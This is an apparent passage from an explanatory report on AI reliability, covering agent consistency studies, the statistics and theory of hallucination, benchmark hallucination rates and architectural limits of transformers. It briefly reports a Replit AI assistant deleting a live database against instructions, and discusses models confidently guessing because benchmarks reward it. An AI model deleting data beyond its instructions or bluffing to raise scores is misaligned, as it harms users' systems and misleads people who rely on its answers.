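An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, to carry out a task. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing, reading files and running code. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors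 in them.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Their overall reliability score rose only slightly over the two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They generally handled failed tool calls and changed formats well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded.

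Newer models made clearer progress in matching their stated confidence to their actual success rate and in following the airline's rules. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not separate successes from failures noticeably better than before. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the user decide which results to check.

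Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller models were often just as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

The scoring formula may also contribute. The consistency score for each task is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give a perfect score of 1, but so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A weak model that always fails a task therefore scores higher than a stronger one that solves it four times out of five, even though most users would prefer the stronger model.

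An agent's overall score also drops if the agent takes different steps or uses different amounts of computation on each run, even when every result is correct. The small rise in that score therefore doesn't mean that users saw almost no improvement in results. The study is better evidence that reliability can lag behind accuracy than it is of the size of the gap. It covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each.

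### Consistent errors and random errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two separately with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. If the right answer is C and a model picks B on all 30 tries, its error is all bias. If its picks are scattered across A, B, C and D, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

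Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same science question, splitting each model's answers into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Errors were substantially more random in the longer group, although accuracy was about the same in both. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but long reasoning may again be a result of confusion rather than its cause.

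Across the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also less random on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

The random share of a model's error can grow even as its answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, made up of 24 bias and 16 variance, and a larger model has a total error of 10, made up of 4 bias and 6 variance. The random share has risen from 40% to 60%, yet the variance has fallen by more than half. The larger model is more dependable, but more of the remaining work is on making it consistent.

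Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy experiment, in which they trained small transformers to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance were lower in larger models, but bias fell faster with size. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps. The experiment is far simpler than anything a commercial model does, so it illustrates the idea but can't establish that it holds for AGI.

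Random errors are easier to correct than consistent ones, because they tend to cancel out when answers are averaged. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, while bias didn't change. A successor could therefore reduce random errors by using more computation on each question, even if it kept the same architecture and training. The extra computation wouldn't help with an image it misreads the same way every time.

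Averaging also works only if the system can try again. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent can compare several plans before it acts, but once it has deleted the data, further attempts may not bring them back. If AGI works through long tasks as today's agents do, it will have to catch such errors before it acts, and much more reliably than a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting on them.

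## Will later systems still state falsehoods with confidence?

Averaging several answers reduces random errors, but it can't correct a model that gives the same false birthday every time. Two kinds of proof seem to show that models will always make such errors. One, from the theory of computation, covers every possible program, and the other, from statistics, covers systems that learn facts from a limited amount of text. Mohsin and colleagues present the proofs together, but the two kinds lead to quite different forecasts.

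### A proof that covers every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave the best-known version of the computational proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, and Mohsin and colleagues build on it. The proof treats a model as a function that takes a string of text and returns an answer. It then uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain every real number:

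1. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The list can be infinite and can include every stage of every model's training, as long as some program could print it.
2. List all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Look up how *h*₀ answers *s*₀, how *h*₁ answers *s*₁, and so on down the list.
4. Define a "true" answer *f* that differs from each of these. If *h*₁ answers "no" to *s*₁, then *f*(*s*₁) is "yes".

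With three models and three questions, the construction looks like this:

| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| *h*₁ | no | **no** | yes |
| *h*₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" *f* | no | yes | no |

Each model's answer differs from *f* in that model's bold cell. A program could compute *f* by running the right model and reversing its answer, so *f* isn't especially difficult to compute.

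But the construction chooses *f* to contradict the models, whatever the facts are. If *s*₂ is "Is Paris in France?" and *h*₂ answers "yes", *f* makes "no" the correct answer. The theorem shows that for any list of models, there is some function that each of them gets wrong somewhere, but not that every model must make a mistake when the function is fixed in advance. For example, if every question has the form "Is this whole number even?", a one-line program answers all of them correctly.

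The proof also doesn't depend on tokens, attention or training, so it holds for any architecture. Mohsin and colleagues add that the theorem still applies when a second model checks for errors, because the two models together are also a program. For a single system the argument is shorter, since we can define the truth as the opposite of whatever it answers. Because the theorem covers GPT-2, an AGI and a superintelligent program, we can't use it to predict whether later systems would hallucinate less than today's models.

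Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must be wrong on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't show this. It assigns question *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, because *k* is smaller than *k* + 1. Question 5 therefore goes to model 5, and so on, so the proof guarantees only one wrong answer per model, as before.

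The claim is still true, and the proof is easy to repair by assigning the questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every model then comes up infinitely often, and *f* reverses that model's answer each time. A pairing function, which gives every pair of whole numbers its own number, produces an order of this kind.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system can make infinitely many errors and still make them too rarely to matter. There are infinitely many possible questions, but only finitely many below any given length. Suppose that all but one in a million of the questions people ask are shorter than a million characters. A system could in principle answer all the shorter ones correctly and still be wrong on infinitely many longer ones, and users would get a false answer at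 most once in a million questions. The result assumes enough good training data, which may be far more than anyone could collect.

One of Mohsin and colleagues' theorems concerns a real problem rather than an invented one. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could put the right answers for those programs in a table, use the model for the rest, and have a method that is always correct. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

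The halting theorem allows only two answers, "stops" and "runs forever". A system that can also answer "I don't know" could run a program for an hour, answer "stops" if it stops in that time, and otherwise say it doesn't know. It would leave infinitely many questions unanswered but never state a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues accept that refusing to answer makes a system incomplete, and they attribute wrong answers to attempting a reply anyway. The halting problem therefore limits what any program can determine, but it doesn't force a program to give wrong answers.

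### Facts that follow no pattern

The statistical arguments are closer to the errors people see. Someone who has learned to add can add two numbers they have never seen, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Each such fact has to be learned separately. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a finite system can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that the number of examples needed to learn *m* of them grows faster than *m*.

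Language models have trouble learning most people's birthdays because those dates appear in the training text once or not at all. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Recording one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people would fit into about 8.5 gigabytes, not counting their names. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

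In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how this affects a model. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a person's birthday that no other statement gives. If one of the 1,000 were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 didn't contain the same fact. This suggests that the next birthday statement from the same kind of text has about a 20% chance of giving a fact the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

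A model whose probabilities match the text will therefore state birthdays it hasn't seen about 20% of the time. Almost all of these statements will be false, because the training text doesn't show which of the 365 dates is right. Kalai and Vempala proved that such a model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in the text, minus corrections that are usually small.

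Kalai and Vempala's result sets no such minimum for facts that usually appear more than once in the training text, or for facts that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. They give references to books and articles as an example of repeated facts, because most publications are mentioned many times. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the theorem does not imply that they must continue. Better training or another architecture might remove them.

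Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − corrections

The factor of two arises because each kind of statement makes up half of the mixture. If the model sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. The corrections are small when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match the text.

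A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Web pages seldom contain the sentence "I don't know when she was born", so a model that often answers this way no longer matches its training text, and the correction term becomes so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed table and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Dietterich's database did the same when it returned "unknown" for Karen Lynch. The bound applies to a model that has just finished next-token training, and post-training can produce a model that it no longer constrains.

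### What guessing earns

Post-training could have taught models to abstain years ago. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing.

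If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average. This average is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess at 30% | Guess at 60% | Guess at 90% | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
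| 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nearly all gave no credit for declining to answer. They proposed that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can adjust how cautious it is. The testing company Artificial Analysis made the same complaint about grading when it announced its own knowledge test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It added that guessing can be useful elsewhere, such as when a programmer wants a model to attempt new code that might not work.

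Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, fit this account. According to their system card, o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about public figures and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% compared with 47%). OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

Later that year, OpenAI compared o4-mini with a successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA:

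| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. The two models had about the same amount of knowledge and differed mainly in how they responded to questions they couldn't answer. This shows a developer can change that behaviour without adding much knowledge. It doesn't show that grading caused the earlier guessing, because the models also differed in other ways. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties and change nothing else.

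Penalties for wrong answers have a limit too. If a well-calibrated model answers whenever it is at least 75% sure, up to a quarter of its least certain answers will be false. Only a model that required complete certainty would avoid falsehoods altogether, and it would hardly answer anything. But a model could also tell the user how sure it is. An answer like "Probably 1962, but I'm not certain" may be wrong, but it isn't a confident falsehood.

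### Long answers and web search

SimpleQA tests models on single facts, but people often want long answers with sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built to test such answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each one, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

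Without web search, models from the same developer hallucinated less as they became larger or newer:

| Developer | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 85.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku | 79.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet | 65.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% |

Size can't explain the whole trend, since GPT-5.2 Thinking is also a later model than GPT-5 and reasons before it answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

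Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from about 60% to about 30%, the best result in the study. On the research questions, the researchers separated reference errors, in which the cited source doesn't exist, from content errors, in which the source exists but doesn't support the claim. With search, Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7%, and its content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had almost the same rate of reference errors, 6.4%, but a content error rate of 51.6%.

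Search nearly solved the problem of invented sources, which fits Kalai and Vempala's view that they are not inevitable. The remaining errors, about what the sources say, have a different cause. A model that has found the right paper doesn't need to remember its contents, so the rarity of a fact in training is a poor explanation for getting it wrong. The model may have read only a summary, or it may have added details that aren't in the paper. A later system with search could make the same errors even if it never relied on memory.

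Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model received its own earlier answers as input. The hallucination rate rose with each turn except in programming, where it fell. The researchers suspect it fell because programming conversations move from broad requests to narrow ones.

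A smaller experiment used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. They tended to abstain when the researchers had made up the subject of the question. They were much more likely to hallucinate about real but obscure subjects, such as rarely cited papers or works in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to fragments about obscure subjects in the training text, which are enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, models need a way to detect when they have little information beyond a name, as well as a reason to abstain.

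HalluHard's rates are high partly because its questions were designed to stay difficult. GPT-5 Thinking with web search had already scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions may contain errors, so a harder test was needed. The newest model tested is also well behind the current ones.

### Reading the AA-Omniscience rate

For newer models, the best public record is Artificial Analysis's test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to measure how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. For the original version, a language model wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, using academic and industry sources. The tested models answer from memory, without search or other tools.

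Its hallucination rate is easy to misread, because correct answers don't enter the formula:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The Russian-language news site bb.lv reported in *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test in April 2026, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, not 86%.

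A model can get a low rate by declining to answer as well as by answering correctly. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In early September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it can hardly have answered many of the questions correctly. xAI's Grok 4.20 set an earlier record of 22% but was well behind the leading models on general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

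This explains an apparent conflict with HalluHard, where larger models did better. HalluHard mostly measures how often a long answer contains something false, and a model that knows more makes fewer such errors. The AA-Omniscience rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, it found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable, and the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model.

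The rate also hasn't fallen steadily from one generation to the next. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of 50%, 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate rose from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then dropped to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate appears to have risen. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% in April, while the September standings imply about 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different line of models. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, but was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to guess when it lacked the answer.

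### The newest figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower, and results from the two versions aren't comparable. The company also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the public questions.

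In the standings of early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, where the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. From these numbers we can work out roughly how each model handled a hundred questions, and how it would do under different penalties:

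| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

(The figures are rounded, so a column may not add up to exactly 100.)

Fable 5.1 gets nine more questions right than Carbon but gives about 17 more false answers. This makes Fable 5.1 the better model for someone who checks every answer, but Carbon is much better for someone who doesn't.

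Within Google's own range, too, the more cautious model answered fewer questions correctly. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't be above 46, and with a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Carbon answered 59% correctly but was more likely to guess. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon has the best net score, not the lowest hallucination rate. The article also reports Google's statement that Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, which can also be true because Google measured this in its own tests.

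These standings may already have changed. By 18 November, the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon had overtaken Carbon in the company's overall ranking (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

That overall ranking now penalises bluffing to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the knowledge test 10% of a model's total score and a low hallucination rate another 5%. If a model knows 60% of the answers and has made no errors so far, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess has more than about a 56% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any guess would help. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high overall score to fewer hallucinations. Google may have trained for this, as the incentive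 account predicts, but we can't tell from the lower rate how the company achieved it.

### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis published very different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |
| Artificial Analysis | 92% | 51% | 45% |

Part of the gap comes from the formula. If Astra answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 51% would mean about 20 false answers, because the rate applies only to the other 40 questions. That is still nearly five times OpenAI's figure, so the questions must matter as well. Artificial Analysis uses difficult questions and allows no search. Live Science notes that OpenAI's figure comes from internal tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked individual claims in ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If it counted individual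 claims for Astra too, easy ones would lower the rate. An answer with one false claim out of 25 has a rate of 4%, but a reader who relies on the false claim is still misled.

OpenAI's published figures also changed. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The changed figures implied a larger improvement, of 79%. OpenAI later restored the original ones.

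Both sources report that Astra hallucinates much less than Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, so Astra didn't lower its hallucination rate simply by refusing more questions that Sol could answer. This makes it better evidence of progress than a model that only answered fewer questions.

### How much of this a successor would keep

Any successor will have gaps in its knowledge, as every learner does. Next-token training adds a tendency to fill those gaps with plausible text. A natively multimodal model trained the same way would start out with this tendency and could also describe images falsely. An AGI would start out with it only if its developers built it on such a model.

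Developers decide to a large extent whether the tendency survives post-training. Carbon and Fable 5.1 are both leading commercial models from the same year, yet one gives a confident false answer to about 11% of the questions it can't answer correctly, and the other to about 69%. If next-token training fixed the rate, two such models should not differ this much. Developers who reward accuracy alone would probably get a successor that also gives confident false answers, however many questions it can answer correctly.

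But developers can't remove the flaw by choice alone, because a model also has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. Models struggled to do this with HalluHard's obscure papers and galleries, as did the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA. If a model can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, a heavier penalty for wrong answers makes it withhold both. Astra's results suggest that training can improve this skill, since its accuracy rose while its hallucination rate fell. No theorem rules out further improvement, but greater knowledge doesn't guarantee it, as Fable 5.1 shows.

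## Which failures come from the transformer, and would another architecture avoid them?

Developers who want fewer confident guesses from a model can change how training scores wrong answers. That won't stop a model from losing track of the steps in a long calculation, a failure that may come from the network's design. Some critics conclude that researchers should replace the transformer.

Critics often use "the transformer" to refer to three separate choices at once: using a network with a fixed stack of attention layers, training it to predict text from left to right, and freezing its parameters when training ends. Engineers can change any of these and keep the others, so replacing only the network may not remove the cause of a flaw.

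### Following a ball under five cups

If a ball starts under the first of five cups and you swap cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, the ball ends up under cup 2. If you make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up under cup 3. Because the order matters, counting how often each cup moved isn't enough to find the ball. The obvious method is to update the ball's position after every swap. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking, and following the values of variables in a computer program is another example.

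A transformer that answers immediately uses the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of components. Following five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups through every possible number of swaps without writing anything down. The argument doesn't apply to four cups or fewer, because their swaps have a simpler algebraic structure.

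The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain failures on short ones. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and keep going until ten rounds have reduced 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so in principle a model with dozens of layers is deep enough for very long sequences. If it fails after a few hundred swaps, the more likely explanation is that it didn't learn such a method in training.

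Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and its predecessor S4, like transformers, can't solve problems outside TC⁰. Both are state-space models, a kind of recurrent network. Recurrent networks look better suited to the task than transformers because they keep a memory of fixed size, called a state, and update it at every token. In state-space models, these updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes the models fast to train.

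Newer recurrent designs allow richer updates. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Gated DeltaNet, which can multiply part of its state by a matrix very close to *I* − 2*kk*ᵀ, where *k* is a vector that depends on the current token. If *k* = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix swaps two numbers, turning (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *a*). Without the factor of 2, it would replace both numbers with their average, and the state would no longer record which was which.

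The team trained small models on lines of code that repeatedly moved values between five variables. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of lines grew. A recurrent network and a hybrid with both kinds of layer stayed nearly perfect at every length tested. Without the factor of 2, the recurrent network scored 22% after 128 updates, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

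### Four kinds of state tracking

Few real tasks involve endless swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore introduces StateBench, a test with four kinds of update. The researchers trained 275-million-parameter models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Update | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet and hybrids |
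|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x = 4, never changed | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so at all lengths |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so at all lengths |
| Change a value using itself | x = x + 5 | Accuracy falls on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so at all lengths |
| Swap two variables | x, y = y, x | Not fully learned even at trained lengths | Learned at trained lengths, but accuracy falls on longer ones |

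The recurrent models did much better, but theory only partly predicted their results. Gated DeltaNet with the factor of 2 can in principle follow swaps in sequences of any length, but the trained models did not learn to do this and failed beyond roughly ten times the length they had trained on. The version without the factor did better than earlier theory suggested on updates such as x = x + 5. The researchers proved that rounding inside the network can make some of these updates possible.

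The advantage was even smaller after ordinary training on text. StateBench also tested Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and Olmo Hybrid, a close relative in which Gated DeltaNet replaces three quarters of the attention layers. Both scored at chance on swaps at every length and reached only about 90% on overwriting. The hybrid's layers could track swaps, but its training apparently hadn't taught them to. Models also did worse when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells instead of in a familiar test format.

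Four commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well when values were set once or overwritten. But their accuracy on swaps and on updates such as x = x + 5 fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Real programs can be difficult in a similar way. In many functions from CruxEval, a test of understanding Python code, changing a variable at almost any step could change the result, as in StateBench's harder sequences.

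### Writing the steps down

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can work out the new position from just the last one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can solve any state-tracking problem with a finite number of states if the number of steps it may write grows in proportion to the input's length. With more steps, up to a fixed power of that length, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

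The extra computing time alone isn't enough. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if it receives blank tokens instead of writing its own steps.

Writing out the steps can take a lot of time and memory. At five tokens per step, 10,000 swaps would take 50,000 tokens, which the model has to generate one after another, and any uncaught error carries into the later steps. Attention also has to store data about every earlier token. With Olmo 3's dimensions, one layer of standard attention needs 512 MiB of memory for about 32,000 tokens, and a common memory-saving version needs 128 MiB. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is. These problems may be why reasoning models still fail on long StateBench sequences, although the test doesn't show whether they wrote too few steps or made mistakes in them.

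Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, add depth without adding text. They pass the vectors through the same layers several times before choosing a token, so a harder problem can get more rounds. If the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, the pairing method works at any length. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model in 2025, and its scores on reasoning tests rose as it used more rounds. But looping provides only the depth, and the model still has to learn the method in training. The intermediate results also stay inside the network, so people can't read and check them as they can with written steps.

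### Combining facts and functions

Some problems are hard because a model has to use one result to find another. Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on three such tasks in *Faith and Fate* (2023): multiplication, logic puzzles and a planning problem. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits and 4% when both had four. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of worked multiplications, after which it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen instead of learning a general procedure. The scores are out of date because the models are old, but the experiment shows that practice on small cases doesn't guarantee a method that works on larger ones.

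Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou (2024) found a limit that does come from attention. Suppose a prompt names the mother of each of *n* people and asks for Ana's maternal grandmother. The model has to look up Ana's mother and then look up that woman's mother. The full list contains about *n* log *n* bits of information. A single attention layer with *H* heads, vectors of *d* numbers and *p* bits per number can bring at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits to the position where the model answers. If

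*n* log *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*

then the layer must get some questions wrong, because it has to choose what to retrieve before it knows who Ana's mother is. A second layer can do the second lookup, so the theorem doesn't stop a full-sized transformer from finding a grandmother. Longer chains of lookups need more layers or more written steps.

Merrill and colleagues tested a harder task, in which a model had to track swaps and also remember a long list of zeros and ones. Each program stored positions from the list in variables and swapped them between variables many times, and the model then had to give the digit at one of those positions. The transformer and the purely recurrent network both got worse as the programs grew longer, while the hybrid stayed essentially perfect. Without the factor of 2 in its updates, the hybrid fell to 57% on the longest programs, where guessing would give 50%.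 The architecture made the difference in this experiment, although the models were small and had been trained on the task.

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with software that follows explicit rules, so it can use a calculator to multiply or run a program instead of predicting the result. The software will be right however long the problem is, provided that the network gives it the right problem.

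### Facts learned in one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) described a failure they called the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but it could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. People write more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which might explain the gap, so the researchers also trained GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name. It supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

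Training from left to right explains this well. A sentence that starts with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict what follows "Tom Cruise", but not what follows her name. The limitation affects facts stored in the model's parameters, and the model can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

Text diffusion models train on a different task, filling in hidden tokens in a passage using the text on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2025, works this way. In its developers' test on lines of Chinese poetry, GPT-4o supplied the next line 83% of the time and the previous line 34% of the time. LLaDA got about half of the next lines and somewhat more than 40% of the previous ones. It nearly closed the gap between the two directions, but partly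 because it did much worse than GPT-4o on next lines.

LLaDA is a transformer, so its result points to the training task, not the network, as a cause of the reversal curse. Later work is less conclusive than it looks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) treats the improvement as real and looks for its cause. Other researchers have proposed DiffER, a method to address the reversal curse in diffusion models, which suggests that some of the problem remains. Guo and Tan also write in *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) that diffusion doesn't fully solve it, but none of their three tests measures whether a model can reverse a fact.

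Developers can also reduce the reversal curse by changing the training data while keeping left-to-right prediction. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary models on normal text plus copies with the word order reversed, and the models became much better at reversed questions. A successor that learns from left to right will therefore keep the reversal curse for facts its training data gives in only one order.

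### Losing details in long inputs

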